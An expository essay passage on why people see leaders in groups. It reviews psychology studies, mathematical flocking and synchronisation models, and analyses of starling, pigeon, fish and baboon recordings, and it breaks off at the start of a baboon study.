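If central control is a beginner's assumption, people who study decentralised systems should rely on it less. In a study published in 2001, Michael Jacobson gave the same problems to undergraduates and to scientists who worked on complex systems. The problems included how ants forage, whether a butterfly in Brazil can influence the weather in Alaska, and how to design a city that provides the most goods and services. In *Complex Systems and Education*, Jacobson reports that the undergraduates tended to assume central control and a single cause, and to expect predictable results. The scientists referred more often to decentralised interaction, several causes and chance. One undergraduate proposed a city with centralised housing and food distribution, while one scientist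 described a model of how the inhabitants would interact.

The difference is real but unsurprising, since the scientists had chosen a field devoted to such explanations. It does not show that their answers were more accurate in general. They might be just as quick to see self-organisation in a group that had a leader, and none of these three problems tests for that error. In the city problem, people also have to imagine themselves as planners, which makes a centralised answer natural.

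The educational psychologist Michelene Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, explains the same kind of error with a more general distinction between *direct* processes, such as the heart pumping blood around the body, and *emergent* ones, such as dye spreading in water. Suppose that 100 dye molecules are in the left half of a dish and 20 in the right, and that each has a one in ten chance of crossing over in the next second. About ten will cross to the right and two to the left, so the dye seems to flow to the right, though molecules on both sides are equally likely to cross.

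Chi holds that students treat emergent processes as direct ones. Chi and colleagues (2012) later wrote that students often attribute emergent patterns to controlling agents with intentional goals, and that they have many other misconceptions. Chi's term "direct" covers far more than centralised control. The University Times, in *Pitt researcher explores why some scientific concepts are so*, describes one of Chi's examples, a student who thought that a drink cools because hot molecules leak out through holes in the cup. This student mistook an emergent process for a direct one without imagining a controller.

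Chi suggested in 2005 that the habit might be innate. A later chapter from the same line of research, *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes*, attributes it to people's familiarity with stories and everyday routines, in which one event leads to the next. This explanation seems more cautious, since students who have heard stories all their lives cannot show what anyone would think without them.

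Teaching seems to help. In *Learning About Emergence and Heat Transfer*, Chi compares learning that diffusion is emergent with learning that a whale is not a fish. Correcting the mistake about whales is easy because students already know what a mammal is, whereas most have no category of emergent processes in which to put diffusion. In the 2012 experiment, students were therefore taught the general features of emergent processes, which helped them learn more about diffusion. In a workshop that Jacobson and Wilensky describe, students aged 16 to 18 spent three days on lectures, discussions and StarLogo models. Afterwards they used emergent explanations on new questions fairly close to what they had studied. The gains from the early StarLogo projects were more fragile, and students often returned to their old ways of thinking in unfamiliar situations.

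After three days of lessons on emergence, a student may give emergent explanations because the lessons have made them the expected answer. A test of whether the student's judgement has improved would have to also include processes such as the heartbeat, whose correct explanation does involve a pacemaker.

### Credit, blame and hidden hands

Organisations usually have someone in charge, so the possible error is to overestimate that person's influence. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich (1985) proposed that people have a romantic idea of leadership and use it to explain company results whose causes are unclear. They compared press coverage of leadership with the performance of companies and the economy, and ran experiments in which people read short accounts of a firm's performance. Readers most strongly favoured the leader as an explanation when the results were extreme. The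 accounts did not establish what had caused the results, so the experiments show which explanations people prefer when they don't know the cause, but not whether those explanations are right.

In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Roberto Weber and colleagues (2001) tested how people explain a group's success or failure when the real cause is known. Their participants played a game in which everyone earns the most if all choose a high number, but a single low choice reduces everybody's earnings. Success is much harder in a large group. If each player has a 90 per cent chance of choosing high, a pair succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a group of nine only 39 per cent. The experimenters picked a leader at random to urge the others to choose high. Small groups generally succeeded and large ones failed. Participants rated the leaders of the large groups as worse, although the leaders differed only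 by chance and the failures were due to group size.

This is the best evidence in this area that people give leaders too much weight, because the experimenters controlled the real cause. Leaders can still make a difference, however. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) studied Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital, a kind of naturally occurring removal test. The firms' profitability suffered, while the absence of other senior executives did not have a similar effect.

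Conspiracy theories attribute events to a hidden controller. Karen Douglas and colleagues (2016) found that people who attributed more agency and intention to things unlikely to have them, such as moving shapes, also agreed with more conspiracy theories. They found the same relationship in a second study that controlled for paranormal beliefs. Because the studies compare people with one another, they can show that some are more ready than others to see an agent behind events, but not that people in general are too ready. Even the least suspicious participants might have been wrong, or the most suspicious might have been right about some of the plots.

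### Which error is more common?

None of the patterns in the StarLogo projects had a leader, so the students could wrongly assume a leader but could not overlook one. Which error people make more often depends partly on how many groups have leaders.

Suppose an observer wrongly reports a leader in 40 per cent of leaderless groups and misses the leader in 20 per cent of led ones. She leans towards seeing leaders. In three settings of 100 groups each, she would make the following errors.

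| Groups with a leader | Leaders wrongly reported | Leaders missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 36 | 2 |
| 50 of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 90 of 100 | 4 | 18 |

In the last setting she mostly makes the opposite error, despite her leaning. She is wrong 22 times, while someone who always answered "leader" would be wrong only ten times. If families, classrooms and firms resemble this setting, assuming a leader is a sensible habit there, and people go wrong when they apply it to ants and traffic. Resnick suggests that experience of such hierarchies is one source of the mindset.

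The habit of inferring an agent might also be sensible if missing a real one does more harm than imagining one. Some psychologists of religion have argued that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because missing a predator is worse than fleeing from the wind. If so, frightened people should be more likely to see agents that are not there. David Maij and colleagues (2019) tested this in a series of experiments and found little sign that they are.

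To measure a bias toward seeing a leader, an experiment needs some displays with a leader and some without. Santiago Castiello and colleagues (2024) used a similar design to study how people perceive chasing. They showed people moving discs, with one disc chasing another in only some of the displays. People who scored higher on paranoia, or on a tendency to find purpose in events, more often reported a chase when there was none. An experiment on leadership could use simulated flocks, with one bird steering the rest in only some of them. It would also need to ask a neutral question, such as "What is happening here?", instead of asking who decided.

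Such an experiment should include people from several countries. About half of Resnick's students were immigrants or first-generation Americans, but all lived in the United States. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng (1994) showed American and Chinese students cartoons of a fish moving in relation to a group. The Americans were more inclined to explain its movement by something within the fish, and the Chinese by the influence of the others. In a later study by Ying-yi Hong and colleagues, students in Hong Kong judged whether a fish in front was leading the group or fleeing from it, and their answers differed depending on whether they had just seen American or Chinese images. Experiments that rely on such brief reminders have often failed to replicate, so the comparison between countries is more reliable evidence. If the difference between countries holds for groups in general, people's readiness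 to see a leader at the front depends partly on their culture.

People can also fail to notice leaders, even from inside the group. John Dyer and colleagues (2008) privately told a few volunteers where to go, then asked the whole group to walk about together without talking or gesturing. Those few led the others there. Jens Krause, one of the researchers, said that in most cases the participants had not realised they were being led. In early 2026, onlookers made a similar mistake about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, when they credited the agents with activity that people were directing.

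## Mathematical models of groups with and without leaders

A modeller knows whether a simulated group has a leader, having written the rules its members follow. If members with identical rules produce a flock or a shared rhythm, a leader is not necessary for that pattern. The Keller–Segel equations showed this for clusters of slime mould cells, and other models have shown it for flocks and synchronised flashing. Some modellers have also added leaders to these groups, which helps to show how much people can tell about a group's leadership from how the group looks.

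### Reynolds's flocking rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, set out to animate flocks of birds on a computer without plotting each bird's path by hand. He remarked that real flocks give a strong impression of "intentional, centralized control", but he gave his simulated birds, which he called boids, no leader. Each boid follows three rules, in this order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby boids.
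2. Match the speed and heading of nearby boids.
3. Stay close to nearby boids by steering towards the middle of them.

Each rule gives an acceleration in some direction. A boid's total acceleration is limited, so the program adds these in order of priority until it reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the rules give 0.7 for collision avoidance, 0.5 for matching and 0.4 for moving toward the middle of the group. Collision avoidance gets its full 0.7, matching gets the remaining 0.3, and the boid ignores the middle of the group until the danger has passed. An early version averaged the accelerations instead. This usually worked, but two accelerations in opposite directions could cancel out and leave a boid flying straight at an obstacle.

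A boid responds only to others within a certain distance, and more strongly to closer ones. At one stage Reynolds had every boid steer towards the centre of the whole flock, which made widely scattered boids all converge on one point at once. He concluded that what people recognise as flocking depends on each member having a limited, local view. Under the local rules, boids released near one another gather, face the same way and change direction together. The flock can also split to pass an obstacle and rejoin on the other side.

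An animator needs the flock to enter the picture on cue, so Reynolds also gave the boids an urge to fly towards a target. A script moves this invisible target along just ahead of the flock. The script therefore controls the route, since it directs the boids as they fly and they would go elsewhere without it. It does not control their spacing or alignment, which still come from the three rules. Viewers would see much the same flock in a film made with the target as in one made without it.

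### The Vicsek model

The physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues independently developed an even simpler model. *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents Part I Fixed Topology* (2003) describes it as a special case of Reynolds's model, in which all members move at the same speed and follow only an alignment rule. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues simulated a version in which the members are points in a square. The square's opposite edges are joined, so a point that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

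At each step, every point takes the average heading of all the points within a distance of 1, including itself, and adds a random error. The error is equally likely to be any angle between −η/2 and +η/2, where η is the noise level. The model averages the headings as arrows, because averaging the angles themselves can give a badly wrong heading. For headings of 350° and 10°, averaging the arrows gives due north, whereas averaging the angles gives 180°, or due south.

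Vicsek and colleagues measured order by adding up all the velocities and dividing the length of the result by the number of points times their speed. The order is 1 if all the points move the same way and close to 0 if their headings are random. If three points head north and one heads east, each at speed 1, their velocities add up to a vector of length √10, so the order is √10/4, or about 0.79.

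The points start at random places with random headings. If they are dense and the noise is low, they all end up moving in one direction. The rules don't favour that direction, and another random start generally leads to a different one. If the noise rises far enough, the common direction disappears. At a density of 0.4 points per unit of area, Vicsek and colleagues estimated the threshold for a very large group at 2.9 radians, which allows errors of up to 83° to either side. On average, points scattered at random at this density have little more than one other point within range. Order can survive so much error partly because the points meet new neighbours as they move, so a heading spreads well beyond the distance at which one point responds to another.

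Physicists have argued over whether order grows smoothly from zero below the threshold or appears in a jump. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports a smooth transition in simulations of up to 131,044 points, and *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* finds that the answer depends on how noise enters the model. The model has no leaders in either case, so the dispute does not affect the point about them.

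*Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) explains why averaging leads to agreement when there is no noise. All the headings converge if chains of neighbours link the whole group often enough, even if the group is never all linked at any one moment. The paper also analyses a group with one extra member, a leader that never changes its heading. The others still average as before, and under similar conditions they converge on the leader's heading, although many of them may never come near the leader. Both groups end up with everyone moving the same way, so an observer cannot tell from the final states which group had the leader.

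### The Kuramoto model

The Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced a similar model for rhythms in 1975. Its members are oscillators, which could stand for flashing fireflies or lamps. Each has a phase θ, its position in the cycle, and a natural frequency ν at which it would run if left alone. With *N* oscillators, the phase of oscillator *j* changes at the rate

dθ<sub>j</sub>/dt = ν<sub>j</sub> + (*K*/*N*) · Σ<sub>k</sub> sin(θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

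If another oscillator is slightly ahead of *j*, the sine is positive and *j* speeds up, while one slightly behind slows *j* down. *K* sets the strength of these adjustments. Every oscillator affects every other by the same rule, so none has a privileged position.

Drawing each phase as an arrow on a clock face and averaging the arrows gives a single arrow of length *r* and direction ψ. As in the Vicsek model, the length measures order and runs from 0 to 1. The equation then becomes

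dθ<sub>j</sub>/dt = ν<sub>j</sub> + *K* · *r* · sin(ψ − θ<sub>j</sub>)

The group's average rhythm therefore pulls on each oscillator with strength *K·r*. An oscillator can stay in step with the group only if its natural frequency is within *K·r* of the group's. The more oscillators stay in step, the larger *r* becomes, and a larger *r* lets more of them do so. Below a critical value of *K*, this feedback is too weak to start.

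The critical value follows from counting the oscillators that keep up when *r* is tiny. Let *g*(ν) be the distribution of natural frequencies, measured from its centre and symmetrical about a single peak there. The oscillators within *K·r* of the centre make up a share of about 2·*K·r*·*g*(0). They do not line up perfectly, because faster ones run a little ahead of the average and slower ones a little behind, and on average each contributes π/4 of a full arrow to the group's order. The contributions of the oscillators that cannot keep up cancel out. The order is therefore

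*r* = 2 · *K* · *r* · *g*(0) · π/4

and *r* cancels, much as the size of the original crowding did in the slime mould model. This leaves

*K*<sub>c</sub> = 2 / (π · *g*(0))

Only the height of the distribution at its centre matters. *Stability of entrainment of a continuum of coupled oscillators* (2017) explains that this is because the oscillators there synchronise first.

A Lorentzian distribution of natural frequencies is a bell-shaped curve with long tails. If its height falls to half at 0.1 radians per second from the centre, its central height is 1/(π × 0.1), or about 3.18, so *K*<sub>c</sub> is 2/(π × 3.18), or 0.2. *Analytical approach to subsystem resetting in generalized Kuramoto models* (2026) gives the general rule that, for this curve, the critical coupling is twice the half-width. In a very large group, a coupling of 0.15 produces no synchrony. At 0.25, *r* is about 0.45 and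 54 per cent of the oscillators keep to the common rhythm. At 0.4, *r* is about 0.71 and 78 per cent do.

The second form of the equation would also fit oscillators that follow an outside clock with phase ψ, but in this model ψ is only the average phase of the oscillators themselves. Once the rhythm is established, someone who recorded a single oscillator could not tell the two arrangements apart. Increasing the coupling strength from zero would distinguish them. If a clock runs at the central frequency and pulls on every oscillator with strength 0.01, about 6 per cent of them follow it, and at 0.1 half of them do. With mutual coupling of 0.1, which is below the threshold, none synchronise.

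### Influence without command

In the models of Vicsek and Kuramoto, all members influence the others by the same rule. Couzin, Krause and colleagues asked what happens if a few members know where they want to go, in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005). In their model, every member turns away from any other that comes too close. If none is too close, it steers towards its neighbours and aligns with them. These rules give each member a desired direction *d*, an arrow of length 1.

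A few informed members also have a preferred direction *g*, perhaps towards food or along a migration route. (This *g* has nothing to do with the frequency distribution above.) The other members have no preference and do not know who is informed. An informed member combines its two directions as

*d′* = (*d* + ω*g*) / |*d* + ω*g*|

where the weight ω is the strength of its preference, and the division makes the result an arrow of length 1 again.

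Suppose an informed member's neighbours draw it north, its preferred direction is east, and ω is 0.5. Then *d* is (0, 1) and *g* is (1, 0), so the weighted sum is (0.5, 1), which points about 27° east of north. If ω were 1, the angle would be 45°. In the main simulations, members could turn by at most 23° in each step of 0.2 seconds, so a member flying north would need two steps to turn 27°.

An informed member's neighbours respond to it as they would to any other member. If an uninformed member has ten neighbours, nine heading north and one heading 23° east of north, their average heading is just over 2° east of north. No member has a preference for north that would undo this small change, and the informed members push eastwards again at the next step. Over many steps, the group turns towards the east.

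Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to reach a given accuracy. In large enough groups, a very small share gave almost the best accuracy possible. The share can fall even if the number does not. For example, if a hypothetical group of 50 needed 10 informed members and one of 200 needed 15, the share would fall from 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Couzin and colleagues mention that about 5 per cent of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest.

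A stronger preference does not always give a member more influence. In groups of 50, the weight that informed members gave their own goal made little difference when one or 25 members were informed. With five informed members, a higher weight made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up, because members that attend mainly to their own goal may leave the others behind.

Couzin and colleagues also modelled groups of 100 in which five informed members preferred one direction and five preferred another. If the directions were close together, the group went between them. If they were far apart, the group took one or the other at random. When a sixth member joined one side, the group took that side's direction, as long as the two directions differed enough. No member counted the preferences, and the informed members had no information about whether they were in the majority.

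The informed members are leaders in the sense used here, but calling them commanders would be misleading. They send no signals and need not know that anyone is following them. The group would move together without them, just as the row of lamps stayed in step without the one that ignored its neighbours. Its eastward course depends on having some informed members, but usually not on any particular one. Dyer and colleagues secretly told some volunteers where to walk, and those volunteers had this kind of influence.

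### Leaders at the front

In Couzin and colleagues' simulations, informed members tend to end up near the front, so an observer who took the animals there for leaders would often be right. The same guess fails in other models. In *Coordination without a leader*, Grobstein and Cyckowski (2010) started with a flocking program in which all the birds follow the same rules, and added buttons that remove or turn a bird. Most flocks have a bird in front, but if the user removes it, the rest stay together and keep their direction. Turning the front bird also has little or no effect. The user can change the flock's course by turning many birds at once, and the more birds the user turns, the more likely the rest are to follow.

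Removing the front bird would not show which kind of flock this was. If ten members knew the way and one disappeared, the other nine would probably keep the flock on course. The result rules out a leader on whom everything depends, but not several members sharing the lead.

A group can have a leader even when all its members follow the same rules. In *Emergence and Collapse of Leader-Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (2026), all the simulated agents predict and move by the same rules, and no rule appoints a leader. The study used three signs of leadership, which were being at the front, keeping a steady heading and having started the formation. In 79 per cent of flocks, the same agent showed all three. The leader was not always the same agent, because the role depended on each agent's history and not on any built-in difference. The term "leaderless model" may therefore be accurate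 for the rules but not for the group they produce.

### The argument from sufficiency

A model that reproduces a pattern without a leader refutes the claim that only a leader could have produced it, but does not show that a particular flock or crowd has no leader. Grobstein and Cyckowski say this about their own program, and add that many real groups probably combine distributed and hierarchical organisation.

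Such a model should still change what an observer believes. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a flock has a leader. She expects a flock with a leader to turn in unison 90 per cent of the time, and a leaderless flock to do so 5 per cent of the time. Seeing a turn in unison then makes her about 95 per cent sure that there is a leader. Reynolds's boids give her a reason to raise the 5 per cent figure. If she raises it to 90 per cent, the same turn leaves her at 50 per cent, so it is no longer evidence for a leader, nor is it evidence against one.

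She could argue that she should prefer the leaderless explanation because it is simpler. This is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes the members, but not if she already knows that some of them are older or have made the journey before. The animals must also be able to do what the model requires. A boid gets its neighbours' exact positions and speeds from the computer's memory. A Kuramoto oscillator responds to every other oscillator, whereas a firefly in a crowded tree probably cannot see all the others.

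Realistic-looking motion is weak evidence for any one model, with or without a leader. *A note on the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions* (2014) observes that almost all models of collective motion produce realistic-looking patterns for some settings, even though their rules differ. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (2026) adds that agreement with measurements of the whole group, such as its alignment or diameter, does not establish that individual fish follow the assumed rule. Adding leaders can also make little difference to the group's behaviour. In *Active Matter Flocking via Predictive Alignment* (2025), members align with the neighbours they are about to have and form cohesive flocks both with and without a subgroup of leaders.

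The same caution applies to claims about which rules a flock needs. Removing a rule from a model can show only that the rule is necessary in that model, although the review *Collective motion* (2010) says that the simplest models are meant to identify the necessary conditions for collective motion. Vicsek's points could not settle into a common heading without their alignment rule, but later models, including the one with phantom targets, produce flocks without any such rule.

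### Predictions that would separate the explanations

To find out whether a group has a leader, an observer needs a test for which the models' predictions differ, such as which direction the group takes each time it starts afresh. A Vicsek flock should set off in a different direction each time, whereas a group whose informed members have a fixed goal should keep taking the same one. Wind or a visible landmark could also produce a consistent direction, so the observer would have to repeat the test in different surroundings.

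Groups with and without leaders differ more sharply in how they respond to noise. If every member of a large flock copied one leader directly, with the same kind of random error as in the Vicsek model, the flock's order would be sin(η/2)/(η/2), which falls smoothly as the noise η rises. Vicsek and colleagues estimated that a large, sparse flock without a leader loses its order at a noise level of 2.9, where the led flock would still have an order of about 0.68. An engineer could test this in robots by adding errors to their steering, but doing the same to birds would be much harder. The contrast would be weaker if most members copied their neighbours and only a few could see the leader.

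Reynolds pointed out that a flock cannot split in models where everyone follows a designated leader, whereas his boids can split to pass on both sides of a pillar. If a real flock splits and both halves stay coordinated, it probably does not depend on one leader. It might still have several leaders, since a group with informed members can also split.

An experimenter who can turn individual members could compare the effects of turning different ones. If a flock has no leader and all members follow the same rules, its response should depend mainly on how many members turn and where they are. If turning one particular member moves the flock wherever that member is, but turning others in the same positions does not, that member has influence that doesn't come from its position.

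Tagging the members and letting the group form many times would also help. If the same animal keeps leading, even from different starting positions, it probably leads because of something it brings to the group, such as knowledge or rank. If different animals lead in different runs, leadership more likely depends on position or on what happened early in each run, as it does in the flocks with phantom targets.

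## Inferring leaders from recordings of animal groups

A modeller can look up which members of a simulated flock lead it, but biologists studying real animals have to infer this from the animals' movements. Since about 2005, high-speed cameras and light GPS tags have let them record each group member's position several times a second. These recordings show the order in which the animals moved, but an animal can move after another without following it.

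### Starling flocks over Rome

On winter evenings, large flocks of starlings wheel over Rome before roosting. In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007) studied which neighbours a starling responds to. They photographed ten of these flights from a museum terrace and reconstructed the positions of up to 2,600 birds at a time.

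Ballerini and colleagues used the spacing of starlings in flocks to infer how far their interactions extend. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind. This pattern weakens for the second and third nearest neighbours, and beyond the sixth or seventh, neighbours lie equally in all directions. Ballerini and colleagues took the point at which the pattern vanished as the limit of the interaction, and compared it across flocks. Nearest neighbours were 0.68 metres apart on average in the densest flock and 1.51 metres apart in the sparsest. The limit was at the same number of birds in both, at a distance of about 1.3 metres in the densest flock and 2.8 metres in the sparsest. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed distance, those two distances would have been the same.

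The result supports the assumption in Reynolds's and Vicsek's models that each member responds only to those near it, although both models define "near" by a fixed distance. It does not rule out leaders, because six or seven is an average over whole flocks, and ten unusually influential birds among 2,600 would hardly change it.

To look for such birds, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues in Rome later filmed 12 turns at 170 frames a second. In *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings* (2013), they compared the accelerations of pairs of birds to find how long after one bird the other turned, and then ranked the whole flock in order of turning. They also checked that the delays added up, which on average they did. For example, if one bird turned 20 milliseconds before a second, and the second 15 milliseconds before a third, the first should have turned 35 milliseconds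 before the third. In each flock, a few birds close to one another turned first, and the turn spread from them at 10 to 20 metres per second.

This is good evidence against a common cause acting on the whole flock. When a flock hears a gunshot, all the birds take off at almost the same moment, so many would tie for the top of the ranking. A turn that begins in one place and travels outward suggests that the birds respond to one another. Standard alignment models predict that a turn fades as it spreads and takes four times as long to go twice as far, but in the real flocks it hardly faded and took only twice as long. Attanasi and colleagues could reproduce this by giving each simulated bird some resistance to changing how sharply it turns.

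*Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2014), a second paper on the turns, examined where in the flock the turns began. The flocks contained 50 to 595 birds and were usually wider than they were long. In nine of the 12 turns, a line from the flock's centre to the first ten birds to turn was more than 60° from the line of flight, so these birds were out to the side. Before the turn, birds near the side tips had strayed from the flock's heading more persistently than the rest. Birds in the middle sometimes strayed just as sharply, but only briefly, and the flock did not follow. A bird at the tip has few neighbours to hold it on course, and may also be uneasy because predators can reach it more easily.

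The turn then rearranges the flock. Each starling flies a curve of the same radius around its own centre, unlike the parts of an aeroplane, which all turn about one point. A bird that was in front of its neighbour therefore ends up beside it, and the birds from the tips end up at the front or back. Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, summarise such findings as showing that starlings lead because of their location, not their rank, and do not remain leaders after the turn. The recordings support the first claim better than the second. They last between 2 and 13 seconds, and only two of the 12 turns came from the same flock, so nobody could check whether the birds that started one turn had also started others, as a starling that kept moving to the edge might.

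### Directional delay in pigeon flocks

Homing pigeons return to their loft, so researchers can record the same birds on many flights. For *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* (2010), Nagy, Ákos and colleagues fitted GPS loggers to 13 pigeons and flew up to ten of them together. The birds made 11 free flights around the loft and four homing flights from about 14 kilometres away. The researchers measured the *directional delay* between each pair to find out which birds followed which.

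The method compares bird *i*'s heading at one moment with bird *j*'s heading a time τ later. The two headings score 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Averaging the scores over the whole flight gives

*C*<sub>ij</sub>(τ) = average over *t* of **v**<sub>i</sub>(*t*) · **v**<sub>j</sub>(*t* + τ)

where each **v** is a heading drawn as an arrow of length 1. The analyst repeats this for many values of τ, including negative ones, and keeps the value with the highest average. If it is positive, *j* tends to do what *i* did a moment before.

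For example, suppose two birds make the same 90° turn:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of *i* | 0° | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Heading of *j* | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 90° |

Comparing the headings of *i* and *j* at the same moments gives an average of 0.84. The average is exactly 1 when *i* is compared with *j* 0.4 seconds later, but only 0.46 when *i* is compared with *j* 0.4 seconds earlier. The average is highest at a delay of 0.4 seconds, so the analyst records *i* as leading *j*.

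Among the real pigeons, 63 per cent of the pairs had a clear leader by this measure, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. In 12 of the 15 flights, the pairs formed a hierarchy with no loops, such as one bird leading a second, the second leading a third, and the third leading the first. Random networks of the same kind are rarely this orderly. The birds' influence on free flights also agreed fairly well with their influence on homing flights, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Influence was unequal, but most birds both led and followed, so it was not concentrated in one pigeon.

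Pairs without a clear leader may be as important as those with one. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) reports that the most common delay between two pigeons was zero, and argues that a strict hierarchy may not fully explain the flock. A delay of zero could mean that two birds influence each other equally, or that both responded to the same thing at once.

A common cause can also produce delays that look like leadership. If every pigeon in a flock follows the same road home and ignores the others, the bird in front reaches each bend first and turns first. At 55 kilometres an hour, a bird five metres ahead of another turns 0.33 seconds earlier, which is close to the average delay that Nagy and colleagues measured. Their method would give this flock a hierarchy with no loops, ordered from front to back.

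Roads or other landmarks probably do not explain the whole result. The ranking was similar when the birds circled over the loft and had no route to follow. The pigeons also responded faster to a partner on their left than to one on their right, which a road would not obviously cause. This difference was about 0.2 seconds in two of the homing flights but less than 0.02 seconds in the other two, so the evidence from it is inconsistent.

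A pigeon that dominates others on the ground, for example by pushing them off the food, is not necessarily one whose turns they copy in flight. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, mention later work showing that the pigeons' leadership network does not correspond to the hierarchy between the birds.

The newest analysis asks whether the hierarchy depends on the size of the flock. Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, used earlier recordings of 30 pigeons that flew 8.1 kilometres home, either alone or in flocks of two, four or eight. In their model, a bird that strays too far from the direction of home corrects its course, and each of the others copies the correction with a probability that depends on the first bird's rank *i*:

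*P*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>−η(*i* − 1)</sup>

The others always copy the top bird. The larger η is, the more steeply influence falls from one rank to the next, and if η is 0, they always copy everyone. With η at 0, the simulated flocks kept more closely to the direction of home than the real ones did. To match the real flights, η had to be large for pairs and smaller for bigger flocks. Estimates of η from the birds' directional delays were similar. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that larger flocks make decisions in a more egalitarian way.

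That conclusion depends on measuring hierarchy by the drop from one rank to the next. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the birds' average delays covered nearly the same range, about a quarter of a second either side of zero, in flocks of every size. Their own formula for the delays implies that the ratio between the top and bottom birds' influence hardly changed with flock size. If the top bird has ten times the influence of the bottom one, influence drops by 90 per cent between the two birds in a pair, but by only 28 per cent from each bird to the next in a flock of eight.

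### Transfer entropy and the hidden signal

Directional delay detects an animal that copies another's heading, but can miss one that responds in some other way, for instance by swerving away. *Transfer entropy* is more general. It measures how much one animal's past improves the prediction of another's next move, beyond what the second animal's own past already reveals. In its simplest form, for animals X and Y, it is

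*T*<sub>X→Y</sub> = *H*(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>) − *H*(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>)

*H* stands for uncertainty, and the upright bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next move given what Y is doing now. The second is the uncertainty that remains given what X is doing now as well. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If the result is 0, watching X does not help to predict Y.

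However, one animal's movements can predict another's without influencing them. Suppose a hidden source, Z, signals left or right at random at every step. The signal takes one step to reach animal X and two steps to reach animal Y, and each animal moves in the direction signalled. X's move at each step then predicts Y's move at the next, although neither animal responds to the other.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
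|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z signals | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| X moves | – | left | right | right | left | left |
| Y moves | – | – | left | right | right | left |

A recording of only X and Y will show Y repeating each of X's moves one step later. Because the signals are random, Y's present move doesn't help predict its next one, so the first term of the formula is 1 bit. X's present move fully determines Y's next move, so the second term is 0. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the maximum when there are only two possible moves. From Y to X it is 0. X appears to be a perfect leader, even though Y would make the same moves if X were not there. Directional delay would also wrongly identify X as the leader, with a delay of one step.

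Recording Z exposes the mistake only if the analyst accounts for Z's signal from the right time step. Y's next move depends on the signal Z sent one step ago. Once the analyst accounts for that signal, X adds no information about Y's next move, and the result falls to 0. If the analyst accounts only for Z's present signal, the result is still 1 bit.

*Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior* (Lord, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes the case in which a third source reaches insect X before insect Y, and the case in which X influences Y only through other insects. To deal with both, the researchers use causation entropy, which measures how much X improves the prediction of Y once the analyst knows what certain other members of the group are doing. They also give a procedure for choosing those members. When they applied the method to laboratory swarms of midges, they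 found more links between distant insects than they had expected. Causation entropy can allow for any source that the researchers recorded, but not for an unrecorded draught or sound, so a link between two distant midges could still come from something that reached both of them.

The same score can come from real influence. Suppose Y changes sides whenever X goes right and stays put whenever X goes left. Neither X's move nor Y's present position is enough to predict where Y will be next, but the two together are. If X's moves are random, the transfer entropy is again 1 bit, but this time removing X would change what Y does. In *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2021) separate such joint information from information that comes from X alone. They warn that transfer entropy can mislead even with only two simulated animals, and that showing causation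 also requires accounting for hidden variables.

Crosato and colleagues used transfer entropy more cautiously, to describe how a turn passes through a school. They recorded 455 U-turns by five rummy-nose tetras, a small fish, in a ring-shaped tank, and calculated transfer entropy at each moment instead of averaging it over time. If observing one fish raises the predicted chance that another will turn from 20 to 80 per cent, and it does turn, the value is log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. If observing the first fish lowers the chance to 5 per cent and the other turns anyway, the value is −2 bits. Fish that had already turned gave positive values for the ones that were turning, and fish that had not yet turned gave negative values. The effect was strongest at a delay of 0.12 seconds. Crosato and colleagues state that these values describe what an observer could predict and may reflect a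 common cause. A common cause seems less likely in a bare tank, where nothing outside the school prompted the turns, than in a river.

### Shared decisions among baboons

Baboon troops have dominance ranks, so an observer might expect the top animals to decide where the troop goes. In 2015 Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues published a study of wild olive baboons in Kenya, in which 25 members of one troop wore GPS collars that recorded their positions every second. They looked for moments when one baboon moved away from another. They counted this as a successful attempt to start a movement if the second baboon followed, and as a failed attempt if the first came back.

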